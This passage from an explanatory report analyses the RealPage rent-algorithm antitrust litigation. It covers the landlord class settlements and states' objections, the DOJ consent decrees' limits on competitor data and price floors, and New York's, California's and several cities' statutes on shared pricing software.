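On 15 October 2026, Judge Crenshaw gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in cash. The tenants' lawyers had negotiated them in two rounds. In the first, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed to pay a little over $141 million (Rico, 2025, *America’s landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*). The second, in May 2026, added 11 settlements worth $218.1 million, according to Multifamily Dive.

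These are some of the payments, including all those of $50 million or more:

| Landlord | Round | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Residential | Second | $56 million |
| Camden | Second | $53 million |
| Mid-America Apartment Communities | Second | $53 million |
| Greystar | First | $50 million |
| Cortland | Second | $18 million |
| BH Management | First | $15 million |
| Lincoln Property | Second | $12 million |
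| Brookfield | First | $5.3 million |
| Rose Associates | Second | $1 million |
| AOG Living | First | $550,000 |

The first-round figures are from Bisnow, a property news outlet. The four largest payers account for $212 million, or 59% of the total.

Greystar's $50 million payment is small for a company that manages more than 946,000 units, at about $53 per unit. Equity Residential, Camden and Mid-America each paid more in total, although Greystar is the country's largest landlord. One possible reason is that Greystar mostly manages buildings for other owners for a fee, while the other three own most of their buildings and keep the rent. Another is that Greystar settled first. The hypothetical case suggests that early settlers should get better terms. These figures are consistent with that, but they don't show whether the difference comes from timing, ownership, the strength of the evidence,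 or how many of each company's units RealPage priced.

The total is small compared with the main academic estimate of the harm. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that joint pricing cost tenants about $105 million a month in 2019. At that rate, the total covers less than three and a half months of a class period that lasted just over seven years. This suggests that the landlords kept most of whatever they gained from coordinating, if they did coordinate. It doesn't show that the tenants' lawyers settled for too little, since a settlement also reflects the chance of losing.

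All the settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether they broke the law. They also agreed to stop giving RealPage nonpublic data for its price recommendations and to cooperate to some degree with the tenants as the case continues. That cooperation may be worth more to the tenants than some of the smaller payments.

### Who can claim the money

Members of the settlement class, whose tenancies must fall between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, have until 29 January 2027 to claim. *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by Hausfeld, another of the tenants' law firms, lists who can't claim: the defendants, governments, companies that license RealPage's pricing software, and those companies' officers and directors.

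Tenants who wanted to keep the right to sue the settling landlords had to opt out by 22 September 2026. Those who did not opt out gave up that right and will be paid only if they file a claim. In August 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Concerned About Misinformation In RealPage Case*, Crenshaw ordered the settlement administrator to write again to eligible tenants. He had found that lawyers for other parties who had joined the case might have wrongly told people that the settlements excluded them.

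The administrator will divide the money in proportion to the rent each claimant paid during the class period, and nobody yet knows what a typical tenant will get, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas renters*. In 2019, RealPage's clients rented out approximately 4.2 million apartments at about $1,780 a month, by Calder-Wang and Kim's figures. If those figures held throughout the class period, the fund would come to roughly 57 cents for every $1,000 of rent. A tenant who had paid $60,000 would then receive about $34 if everyone claimed, or $340 if the tenants who claimed had paid only a tenth of all the rent. Both amounts are before legal fees and other costs.

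Tenants whose landlords did not license the software get nothing, even if those landlords raised rents in response to higher rents nearby.

### RealPage has not settled with the tenants

The order quoted in Strupp's article of 3 November 2026 dismisses the action only "as to the Settling Defendants", and RealPage is not among the 41 companies that Angeion Group names as settling. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* also describes the case the deals resolve as one against corporate landlords. News reports from October and November 2026 can still leave the impression that the whole case is over. The headline of Strupp's article says that the case "wraps", and the article begins by reporting that the parties had settled a major lawsuit.

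Robins Kaplan, which helped negotiate the settlements, writes that the litigation continues against additional defendants. The firm and Hausfeld both still list RealPage as a defendant, but their lists are weaker evidence than the settlement documents because they also include landlords that have settled. Essex Property Trust, UDR, Independence Realty Trust and Morgan Properties are on the lawyers' lists but not on the list of settling companies, though some of them may no longer be in the case.

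Law360's October report *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* refers to a "possible settlement" in the litigation, which most likely means the landlords' deals, then awaiting final approval, rather than a new one. RealPage had therefore not settled with the tenants when the court approved those deals, and it has paid nothing under them.

Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without having to pay damages. That is less generous than it sounds, because the department could not have recovered the tenants' overcharge on their behalf. In a civil antitrust suit, the federal government can ask the court to change a company's conduct, but it can recover damages only for its own losses, for instance as a buyer.

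The federal settlement may still save RealPage money. If the Justice Department wins a final judgment after a trial, the Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs use it as initial proof against the same defendant, who then has to rebut it. The rule doesn't apply to a consent decree entered before anyone has testified. RealPage's agreement resolved the federal claims without testimony, so the tenants would have to prove their whole case.

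RealPage is now in much the same position as the last defendant in the hypothetical case, with dozens of former co-defendants obliged to help the tenants. It may think it can win, or the tenants may be asking for more than it will pay. It was still fighting in February 2026, when the judge in the Middle District of Tennessee refused the tenants' request to quash subpoenas from RealPage and Equity Residential, according to Law360's chronology of the case. Equity Residential agreed to pay its $56 million two months later, but RealPage did not settle.

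A small landlord in RealPage's position could argue that it could not pay a judgment of $1 billion or more. That would be harder for RealPage to argue, because its owner, Thoma Bravo, paid $10.2 billion for it.

### Payments to states

States have collected much less than the tenants have. In November 2025, Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, including $621,988 for Massachusetts, according to MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties in June 2026, and that a federal judge in North Carolina entered the judgment that month.

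The District of Columbia is suing separately and has settled with several landlords. *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case* (Brown, 2026) reported the payment from two of them in June. Two more agreed in September to pay a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Kentucky settled its own claims against Greystar in July, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*.

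Excluding Kentucky, these payments total $24.7 million, about 7% of what the landlords agreed to pay the tenants. They also show little obvious relation to size. Greystar and LivCor paid the same amount to groups of nine states, while two landlords paid more than either of them to a single city.

Like the private deals, the states' settlements leave fault undecided. In the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), LivCor denies any wrongdoing, and the parties agree that nobody may use the judgment as evidence in another proceeding, so tenants who wanted to sue LivCor could not use the $7 million settlement to prove wrongdoing.

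### The attorneys general's objections

Some states thought that the private settlements would cost their residents too much. Since 1976, federal law has allowed state attorneys general to sue for treble damages on behalf of their states' residents. But if those residents have already settled through a private class action, the state may have no damages left to recover.

In October 2025, four attorneys general asked Crenshaw to hold off on approving the first round of settlements, which they called "weak". Their states were already suing many of the same landlords in other courts. They warned that the deals could interfere with those suits, as PYMNTS, a business news site, reported from a Reuters article. The landlords replied on 3 November, according to Law360's record of the Middle District of Tennessee case, and Crenshaw gave preliminary approval later that month.

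The attorneys general of the District of Columbia and four states then asked to intervene in the Tennessee case, which would have made them parties to it. The tenants and landlords opposed the request in June 2026, arguing that the private settlements already covered any damages the states might seek for their citizens.

Crenshaw denied the states' request to intervene on 16 July. MLex's *State AGs denied intervention in US private settlements with property managers* (2026) quotes his order, which called the states' reading of the settlements "incomplete, if not erroneous" and their worry about their enforcement powers "more imagined than real". The parties had preserved the states' authority to seek civil fines and injunctions.

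That answered only part of the objection, because the same ruling barred claims on behalf of residents, Law360 reported. Tenants covered by the private deals will get only their share of the settlement fund from a settling landlord.

The landlords' bargaining argument is fairly strong, because a landlord would not pay $50 million to settle claims over its rents if a state could sue the next day for the same overcharge. Without the release, the tenants would have received lower offers or none. The states can fairly answer that most tenants never chose the lawyers who negotiated for them, and that a tenant who missed or ignored the notice may have given up a claim for treble damages and received nothing.

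The ruling is harder to apply to RealPage, which has signed none of the private deals, so their releases should not ordinarily protect it from claims for residents' damages. But Law360's summary treats RealPage and the landlords alike. If the bar extends to RealPage, the company has gained part of the benefit of a settlement without paying for one.

In the autumn, the states again asked to intervene. Crenshaw refused but said he would consider their objections to the terms. He gave the settlements final approval on 15 October.

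### Passing the cost to someone else

The company that owes tenants money under a settlement may not be the one that bears the cost, because the owner, the manager, the vendor and their insurers may have agreed to cover one another's losses. These contracts matter more because antitrust law doesn't divide the bill among defendants.

Management contracts commonly require a building's owner to cover the manager's losses from running the building, unless the manager was grossly negligent or deliberately broke the law. Under such a clause, Greystar could in principle ask the owners of the buildings it manages to help pay its $50 million settlement. The owners would reply that price fixing falls within the exception, and Greystar would answer that it has never admitted to price fixing.

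The owners would usually gain more from a higher rent than the manager would. Suppose a manager earns 3% of the rent and coordination adds $25 a month. The manager receives 75 cents and the owner keeps $24.25, before the vendor's fee. If the tenants sue only the manager and the owner contributes nothing, the party that gained least from the overcharge pays all the damages.

A landlord might also ask its software vendor to cover its damages. Vendors often promise to defend clients against claims that their software infringes a patent or copyright, but a promise to cover antitrust damages would be a much larger commitment. Many software licences also limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the client paid over some period. Even if a vendor had promised to cover antitrust damages, a court might refuse to enforce the promise for a deliberate violation, because a company that could pass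 on its damages would have less reason to obey the law.

Many business insurance policies exclude antitrust claims, and California law forbids insurers to cover losses that a policyholder causes wilfully. A landlord that settles without admitting anything has a better claim on its policy than one that loses at trial, because no court has found that it acted wilfully. This may be another reason to settle, although the insurer can still dispute the claim.

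A landlord that sued RealPage to recover its settlement payment would have to blame the software for exposing it to price-fixing claims while still denying that it had fixed prices. If the landlord complained that RealPage had misused competitors' data, RealPage could ask when the landlord first learned that its recommended prices depended on that data.

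## What the consent decrees require of the vendor and the landlords

The settlements in the Justice Department's suit deal with conduct rather than money. RealPage has to change its software, and the landlords have to be careful about which software they use. The parties filed RealPage's consent decree on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 18 May 2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. The headline is almost certainly right, because preliminary approval is a stage in class settlements, not federal decrees. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported a day later that the judge had approved the decree.

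RealPage had 180 days from the court's interim order to make most of the changes. If the judge signed that order on the day the parties filed it, the deadline was 23 May 2026.

### Data in operation and data in training

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for RealPage's use of competing landlords' records in runtime operation and in model training. Runtime operation is anything the program does while pricing a building, such as calculating tonight's recommended price for a one-bedroom. Model training comes earlier, when RealPage fits the formulas that the program later applies to its clients' buildings. A program that reads the actual rent across the street tonight can respond to it by morning. A formula based on old leases from many cities may contain a general pattern, such as how often tenants renew after a 5% increase, but it contains very little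 information about the building across the street.

When its software generates rents for a building, RealPage must stop using nonpublic data from buildings with a different owner, with two narrow exceptions. The rule applies even when the buildings share a manager, so if Greystar runs two neighbouring buildings for different owners, RealPage can't use one building's leases to price the other.

RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' nonpublic records if the records are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the decree to the public, reports that only about 7% of leases run for more than a year. The decree therefore treats a copy of the database as free of active leases once it is 16 months old. Only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer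 may be trained on other landlords' rents, because a renewal offer is itself a rent. The other two models may be trained on other kinds of records, such as applications.

AIRM's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities or neighbourhoods, and any new model that learns from such data must treat the whole country alike. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the largest local market described in its complaint. This reasoning does not hold for the District of Columbia, which the decree counts as a state although it is only part of a metropolitan area.

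### One recommended price, before and after

The building in the earlier example charges $2,000 for a one-bedroom, while its peers charge between $1,850 and $2,200 after discounts. The table shows what RealPage's programs could use to recommend a rent for that building.

| Input | Before | Under the decree |
|---|---|---|
| The building's own leases, visitors and applications | Yes | Yes |
| Rents that competitors advertise | Yes | Yes |
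| Rents that competitors actually charge | Yes | No |
| Competitors' expected vacancies, from their lease records | Yes, if the landlord chose this | No |
| Records of another owner's building, as a surrogate | Yes | Only from another metropolitan area, if the owner has no comparable building, and until the building has two years of its own records |
| RealPage's surveys of landlords | Yes | Only surveys up to 30 September 2024 |
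| Competitors' rents that the landlord enters itself | Yes | Yes, but only for that landlord |
| Models that learned from other landlords' records | Yes | Yes, within the limits on age, rents and geography |

The decree expressly allows RealPage to go on collecting landlords' records for permitted uses.

The data rules are weakest on the information landlords enter themselves. In its explanation, the Department says recommended prices will rest solely on public data and the landlord's own nonpublic data, but the text of the decree exempts anything a landlord types in about a competitor. David Fisher, a lawyer, objects in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) that in a concentrated market one landlord could collect its competitors' plans and enter them all. Collecting them might itself be illegal, but the government would have to find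 out about it. Fisher also thinks RealPage may train its models on these entries, but the decree forbids that.

Fisher also worries about the wording of the data rules. The decree protects the data of "unaffiliated" properties, meaning those whose owner differs from the owner of the property being priced. He fears that RealPage could read the term as covering only landlords who don't license its pricing software, which would let it keep pooling its clients' data. Fisher thinks the broader reading is the proper one, and the decree's strict conditions on using a surrogate's records support him, since they would make little sense if RealPage could use every client's current records anyway.

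### Price cuts and overrides

Suppose yesterday's recommended price was $2,000 and AIRM now calculates a best rent of $1,950. Previously, the governor might have raised that to $1,995. RealPage may now limit daily changes only by a percentage that the landlord chooses and that applies equally to increases and decreases. A 3% limit would allow the program to recommend the full $50 cut, while a 2% limit would stop it at $1,960.

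The peers' minimum rent is no longer an absolute floor. If recommended prices can exceed the top of the market range by 5%, the landlord must be able to let them fall 5% below the bottom. The range now has to come mostly from public rents. If advertised rents are typically higher than actual ones, as RealPage's lawyer says, the range in the example might move up to between $1,900 and $2,250. A landlord that left the floor in place would then have a higher minimum than before, while one that allowed 5% on each side could go down to $1,805.

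RealPage also has to give up revenue protection, because its software may no longer lower a building's target number of leases except to round it. Once a floor plan reaches its target, the software must base the sold-out price on the building's own records. RealPage's rule from before 2022 did this, so it seems to comply.

Auto-accept remains available, but each landlord must set its own limits rather than inherit RealPage's defaults. A landlord could still enter the same numbers as those defaults.

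Under its decree, RealPage may not obstruct overrides of its recommended prices, reward landlords for accepting a recommended price, or give its own staff incentives to get landlords to accept one. But landlords may still use the software to record why their managers rejected a price. The decree also doesn't stop a landlord's head office from telling managers to accept every recommended price, a decision that was already largely the landlord's.

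### Surveys, meetings and supervision

RealPage must stop surveying landlords for nonpublic data to use in its pricing software or in advice on rents. A rent that a landlord quotes to someone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter counts as public. Markman treated the rents quoted to Yardi's callers in much the same way. Information that a landlord gives RealPage directly counts as public only if the public can readily get it too.

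RealPage may discuss how the software works at its user groups, but not pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data. Its antitrust compliance officer must make sure that someone with antitrust training attends. If a client raises a prohibited topic, as one did by asking the group whether to "remove hesitation", the officer has 30 days to send the government the chat and a list of everyone present. The pricing advisers may still discuss rents with one client at a time, using that client's data and public information, and must attest under penalty of perjury that they haven't passed on anyone else's data. The decree doesn't stop one adviser from working for competing buildings.

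The Department selects a monitor, whom RealPage pays, to check compliance with these terms for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The monitor can interview RealPage's employees and inspect its code and its records of how it trains its models. The monitor's reports go to the government and are confidential, so tenants suing RealPage can't get them just by asking.

The decree lasts seven years, but the government may end it after four. If RealPage breaks it, the government can seek a finding of contempt and need only show that a violation more likely than not occurred, a lower standard than courts usually apply to civil contempt. Fisher points to the Department's 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster. The Department considered its terms clear, but a decade later it had to ask a court to clarify and strengthen them. RealPage has agreed that a court may enforce a specific and reasonably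 detailed term of its decree "whether or not it is clear and unambiguous on its face", which should make such disputes easier for the government to win.

RealPage also promised to help the Department pursue the remaining landlords, including by making up to 25 employees available for interviews. That promise takes effect only if RealPage settles with all the states that were suing alongside the Department when the court issued its interim order. This condition had probably not been met when the judge approved the decree. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, that the state's case was still active, although MLex's headline mentions the states. The decree also preserves the right of any attorney general who has not settled to continue suing, so it gives RealPage only a weak defence against the states.

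### The landlords' decrees

Cortland was the first landlord to settle, in January 2025. It had to stop using pricing software from RealPage or any other outside vendor, or accept a monitor, according to the Justice Department (2025). Greystar, by contrast, can use outside software without a monitor if it obtains a certificate that the product meets the limits on competitors' data, according to the Justice Department. Judge William Osteen approved Greystar's decree on 2 March 2026, Courthouse News Service reported. LivCor's proposed decree of December 2025 would bar it from sharing sensitive information with other landlords and require it to cooperate with the government, according to the Justice Department.

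Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed to similar terms in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) gives it several options:

- It may use its own program, RaMi, as long as the program takes no nonpublic data from other landlords and doesn't pool rents or occupancy from Willow Bridge buildings with different owners.
- It may use RealPage's software, without any certificate, once the court has entered RealPage's decree.
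- It may use another vendor's software if the vendor certifies that it meets either the limits in Willow Bridge's decree or those in RealPage's.

If Willow Bridge uses uncertified outside software, or a court finds another violation of the decree, the government can have a monitor appointed at Willow Bridge's expense. Microsoft Excel and similar spreadsheets don't count as pricing software, which fits the courts' view that competitors may buy the same ordinary tool. But Willow Bridge can't put a competitor's confidential rents into a spreadsheet, because a separate provision bans using such data to set rents, however the company gets it.

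That ban also closes much of the gap that Fisher found in RealPage's decree. Willow Bridge may not ask competitors for nonpublic data, give them its own, or set rents using data they send, whether by email, phone or shared document. It also may not agree with other landlords to use a particular program. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says this reduces the risk that competitors will agree to adopt the same software, which is the kind of agreement Harrington designed his test to detect. RealPage's many clients outside the federal suit have made no such promise to the government, so only antitrust law and any private settlement restrict them.

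The Department proposed another landlord decree in September 2026, this time with Pinnacle, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* in that case.

### Designing the program and using it

The table compares RealPage's duties with Willow Bridge's.

| Subject | RealPage, which designs the software | Willow Bridge, which uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' current nonpublic data | Must remove it from the calculation of rents | Must avoid software that uses it |
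| Competitors' older data in training | May use it within limits | May not use it in RaMi, but may use RealPage's models |
| Rules that limit price cuts | Must redesign them | Must choose software that complies, and may set its own floor |
| Contact between landlords | Must keep pricing strategy out of its meetings | Must stay away from RealPage's meetings and not trade data |
| Proof | Code, training records and sworn statements | A vendor's certificate where needed, staff audits and sworn statements |
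| Monitor | For at least three years | Only for uncertified software or after a violation |

The Department has put most of the technical duties on the vendor, which can see the code. A landlord can't reasonably be expected to find out which leases a vendor used to train a model, but it can monitor whom its own staff email. Willow Bridge's compliance officer must therefore audit the company's revenue managers and at least 12 randomly chosen employees who manage buildings every year.

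A certificate may also help establish who is at fault later. A landlord with one could argue that it asked the right question and received a false answer, and the vendor could no longer argue that the landlord should have known. The ban on using software that pools data has no exception for a landlord whose vendor misled it, but a court would probably treat that landlord more leniently than one that never asked.

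The arrangement gives RealPage a small advantage over its competitors, although the Department had accused the company of monopolising the market for this software. Yardi would have to certify its program before Willow Bridge could use it without a monitor. RealPage would not, which makes sense because it has a monitor of its own. The Department also hopes to encourage new competitors, and Willow Bridge may license RaMi to other landlords if the program meets the same limits.

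### No payment and no admission

The main public complaint about RealPage's settlement is that the company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. ProPublica reported that RealPage told clients to expect no disruption, because the settlement would formalise changes it had "already made or planned". If that is true, RealPage would have changed its software without the government's lawsuit, which lasted more than a year.

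The Department replies that the decree avoids the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. At trial it would have asked for much the same terms: an end to sharing nonpublic data, to features that align prices, and to discussions of strategy at RealPage's meetings. After receiving eight public comments, it stood by the decree in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Department also told the court the decree fully resolves the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents.

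This is a reasonable answer about the money, since the Department couldn't have recovered the tenants' overcharge anyway. It is also a fair answer about the changes already made, because a company that changes its software voluntarily can change it back when the lawsuits end, whereas RealPage would now risk contempt. But a trial might have produced a ruling on whether RealPage's design broke the law, and the decree doesn't settle that. Other vendors may now treat its terms as a guide to what is legal, as Fisher warns, although no court has ruled that software following them is legal.

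### Whether the harm depends on pooled data

Fisher's most important objection is that the decree restricts data but leaves RealPage free to give competing landlords the same pricing rules. In his hypothetical, RealPage uses no nonpublic data and recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a market. Each client, expecting its competitors to have received similar advice, could then raise its rent by 10%.

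The example leaves out each landlord's incentive to undercut the others, which the decree should strengthen. RealPage can no longer use one client's actual rents to set another's price, so if a landlord quietly offers a free month, the software is less likely to adjust a neighbour's rents in response. Landlords also lose the meetings where they told one another their plans. But the decree has no rule about what the software should maximise, so it could still use advertised rents to maximise its clients' joint profit. The Department could bring a new antitrust case over such a design, since it gave up only claims about RealPage's conduct before August 2024.

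The program could also recommend the cartel price without a shared objective. The economic models showed that a program using only a building's own records can do so by mistake, and the decree allows the use of those records. The decree bars RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for buildings with different owners in one metropolitan area, but it doesn't specify how different the curves must be. This is one of its few limits on sharing a rule rather than data.

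Another reason for doubt is that Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among LRO's users, even though those users pooled little data. Some of them may have typed in competitors' confidential rents, but RealPage's decree still does not rule out that practice.

Fisher also argues that RealPage can make up for the limits on training with detailed public data from sources such as Zillow. If it can't, he says, the limits undermine the claim that the software helps landlords cut rents quickly in a slump. The second point is weaker, because the program may still use a building's own current visits and applications, which would show falling demand there even if the model was trained only on old leases.

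Fisher asks the Department to keep watching rents in the markets named in its complaint. For five years, the Department can reopen the case and ask for further remedies if it decides that the decree has failed. The court can grant them if there is a reasonable probability that the decree did not fully fix the problem. Researchers could look for the same evidence. If users' rents still rose and their occupancy still fell as more of their neighbours adopted the program, pooled data would no longer be a likely explanation.

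## Statutes that make landlords or vendors liable for using shared software

A consent decree binds only the companies that sign it, but a statute can cover every vendor and landlord in a state. A statute can also spare tenants from having to prove an agreement among landlords, which has been the hardest part of many of the lawsuits. New York did both in October 2025. California changed its law the same month but mostly kept the requirement to prove an agreement.

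### New York's amendment to the Donnelly Act

The Donnelly Act is New York's counterpart to the Sherman Act. The amendment, S.7882, took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). It applies to programs that perform a "coordinating function". As defined in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), such a program does three things:

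1. It collects rents, supply levels, or lease end and renewal dates from two or more owners or managers.
2. It processes that information by computer, which includes training an algorithm on it.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to an owner or manager.

The definition excludes market reports that list average rents without making recommendations, and spreadsheets that contain only the landlord's own leases. It covers old data as well as new, so a program trained on competitors' old leases can comply with RealPage's federal decree and still be illegal in New York. Programs that calculate legal rent limits under rent stabilisation or an affordable housing scheme are exempt.

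New York is more lenient than the decree in exempting data from several owners if the same company manages all their buildings. Greystar could therefore use one client's leases to price a neighbouring client's apartments, as long as its program used nobody else's data. The decree forbids RealPage from doing this.

The amendment has separate rules for landlords and vendors. A landlord breaks the law if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets or adjusts rents based on the recommendations of such a program. The statute treats this as an unlawful agreement even if no other landlord is involved. Read literally, it could apply to a landlord that is the vendor's only client in the state.

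The landlord rule also makes most of the argument about acceptance rates unnecessary, because a manager who charges $2,030 when the program recommends $2,050 has arguably still based the rent on the recommendation. A landlord that supplies data but ignores the recommendations doesn't break this rule, though it might be liable under the Sherman Act for exchanging information.

The statute doesn't specify what a landlord has to know. The law firm Rosenberg & Estis reads it to cover owners who are aware that an algorithm is being used improperly, or of a substantial risk that it is. To be liable on that reading, a landlord must know or suspect how the program works, but it doesn't have to want higher rents or know which competitors use the program. Greystar's director testified that she understood the data pool, so she would have trouble denying that knowledge. An owner that left pricing to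 its manager and never heard about the software would have a better defence, although the statute covers even people with a partial or indirect stake in a building.

The vendor rule forbids anyone to knowingly or recklessly "facilitate an agreement" between two or more landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing a program that performs a coordinating function for them. RealPage reads this as making the licence itself illegal, but the words could also mean that licensing is one way of facilitating an agreement that the state still has to prove. The difference would matter a great deal if a court struck down the landlord rule, but it hardly matters while that rule is in force, because the landlords' use of the program counts as an agreement.

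An agreement among landlords not to compete could already violate New York's Donnelly Act, according to *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The amendment to the act also stops a third party from doing for competing landlords what they could not do directly.

According to RealPage, a violation is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $1 million for a corporation, or up to $100,000 and four years in prison for an individual. The attorney general can instead sue for a civil penalty of up to the same amount for each violation. Private plaintiffs may be able to recover treble damages and legal fees, according to Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). Tenants would presumably still have to show that they overpaid. A landlord whose unlawful "agreement" involved nobody else would also have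 a good argument that it owes damages only to its own tenants, whereas a member of a conspiracy under federal antitrust law can owe damages to the tenants of every member.

A separate New York State Senate bill, the *New York Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act*, would instead attach liability to "consciously parallel pricing coordination", which it defines as a tacit agreement between owners to change or maintain prices. Depending on how courts read "tacit agreement", this might cover landlords who merely follow one another's rents, as the gas stations did in Ohlhausen's desert town.

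### California's AB 325

California's Assembly Bill 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law, with effect from 1 January 2026, and applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The definition does not distinguish public data from confidential data, and is broad enough to include a shared spreadsheet of competitors' advertised rents. Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself.

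The bill created two offences. The first is to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy that unlawfully restrains trade. Plaintiffs must still prove the agreement, and price-fixing agreements were already illegal, so this offence adds only modestly to existing law. It helps tenants mainly by covering distribution as well as use, which makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it only sold a tool.

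The second offence is using or distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. It does not require an agreement among competitors. The most likely offender is a vendor, and a landlord who gives in to the coercion doesn't commit this offence by doing so.

AB 325 does not define coercion, and most of what RealPage and Cendyn allegedly did would be borderline. Requiring a property manager to write down her reasons for an override is probably not coercion, especially if her own employer set up the procedure. Scoring each hotel on its overrides comes closer to coercion. Threatening to cancel the licence of any client that charged less than the recommended price would be the clearest case, but RealPage denies punishing clients for declining a price. Another California law, AB 316, would also bar a vendor from arguing in its defence that an AI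 caused the harm autonomously.

AB 325 also changed what plaintiffs must allege in any Cartwright Act case. Their complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that each defendant acted independently. Judge Crenshaw had already refused to require such facts in the tenants' complaint in Tennessee. The new rule helps most in California's state courts, since federal judges generally apply federal pleading rules even to state-law claims.

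The tenants who sued Yardi in Alameda County got past the pleading stage but later lost because they had no evidence of an agreement, so an easier pleading standard would not have saved their case. New York's statute might well have changed the result. Revenue IQ can take rents that landlords quote to Yardi's callers, process them by computer and recommend a rent. That seems to satisfy all three parts of the statute's definition of a coordinating function, so the code that cleared Yardi and its clients in California could be evidence against them under this law. The landlords typically picked the comparable buildings themselves, so they could hardly say they didn't know.

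### City bans

San Francisco passed its ban in 2024, before either state acted. It forbids vendors to provide landlords with an "algorithmic device" for setting rents or occupancy levels, and it forbids landlords to use one. The city does not have to prove an agreement, but the ban covers only programs that use nonpublic competitor data to advise the landlord. Removing landlords' names does not make the data public. Philadelphia adopted much the same definition. Multifamily Dive also lists bans in Jersey City, Providence, Minneapolis and Seattle.

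San Francisco's law covers only nonpublic data, so vendors can comply fairly simply by using only public listings and the client's own records. Even RealPage's current programs might not comply, because the city could argue that a model trained on competitors' old leases relies on nonpublic data. A landlord could probably use LRO legally by typing in advertised rents, but not rents that a competitor had disclosed in confidence.

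The table compares the rules in New York, California and San Francisco.

| Rule | Who is liable | For what | State of mind | Are public data covered? | Must the plaintiff prove an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's landlord rule | Owner or manager | Basing rents on the recommendations | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Probably | No |
| New York's vendor rule | Anyone who facilitates, chiefly the vendor | Facilitating an agreement, including by licensing the program | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Probably | Disputed |
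| California's agreement rule | Vendor and landlord | Distributing or using the algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement | None stated | Yes | Yes |
| California's coercion rule | Whoever coerces | Coercing another to adopt the recommended price | None stated | Yes | No |
| San Francisco's ban | Vendor and landlord | Providing or using the program | None stated | No | No |

### Two landlords who use only public listings

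Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. One buys a pricing program in March and the other buys the same program in June, and they don't discuss it with each other. The program reads rents on public websites and recommends a rent to each landlord, and both accept the recommendations. The vendor has told them where the data come from but hasn't pressed them to follow the recommendations.

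In New York, both landlords have probably broken the law. The program collects rents, processes them and recommends a price, and each landlord knows this. Their best defence is that the statute covers prices collected "from" owners or managers, which could mean only data that landlords hand over, not advertisements that a program finds online. Multifamily Dive cites the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which describes the ban as covering pooled data that owners or managers provide. But an advertised rent also comes from a landlord, and the statute has no exception for public data. According to a transcript that RealPage quotes, when opponents asked one of the bill's sponsors about small landlords who use ChatGPT to analyse data from the internet, the sponsor said this "may fit the profile of price fixing".

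The vendor would probably be liable as well, since it licensed the program to two competing landlords and knows what it does.

Landlords can violate New York's law even if the program does not raise the rent. In the earlier example, the competitive rent was 33.33 and the cartel rent was 50. If the program recommends 33.33, both landlords have still broken the law, but their tenants have no overcharge to recover. If it recommends 50, each tenant could claim three times the difference, or about 50 for every month of the lease.

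Under California law, the program is a common pricing algorithm because two landlords use it and it draws on competitors' data. But neither the landlords nor the vendor is liable, even if the program recommends 50, because the landlords have made no agreement and the vendor hasn't coerced anyone. The easier pleading standard doesn't help the tenants, since separate purchases and public data don't make an agreement plausible.

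A few more facts could change the result in California. If the vendor had invited both landlords to join a plan to raise rents, and each had signed up knowing that the other was signing up too, a judge who reasoned as Lasnik did in Seattle might let the tenants sue. If the vendor had threatened to cut off the second landlord for charging 37.50, the vendor, but not the landlord, could be liable for coercion. San Francisco's ordinance would not apply in any of these versions, because the program uses no nonpublic data.

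### Whether a recommended price is protected speech

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025, before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. It had sued Berkeley on similar grounds that April.

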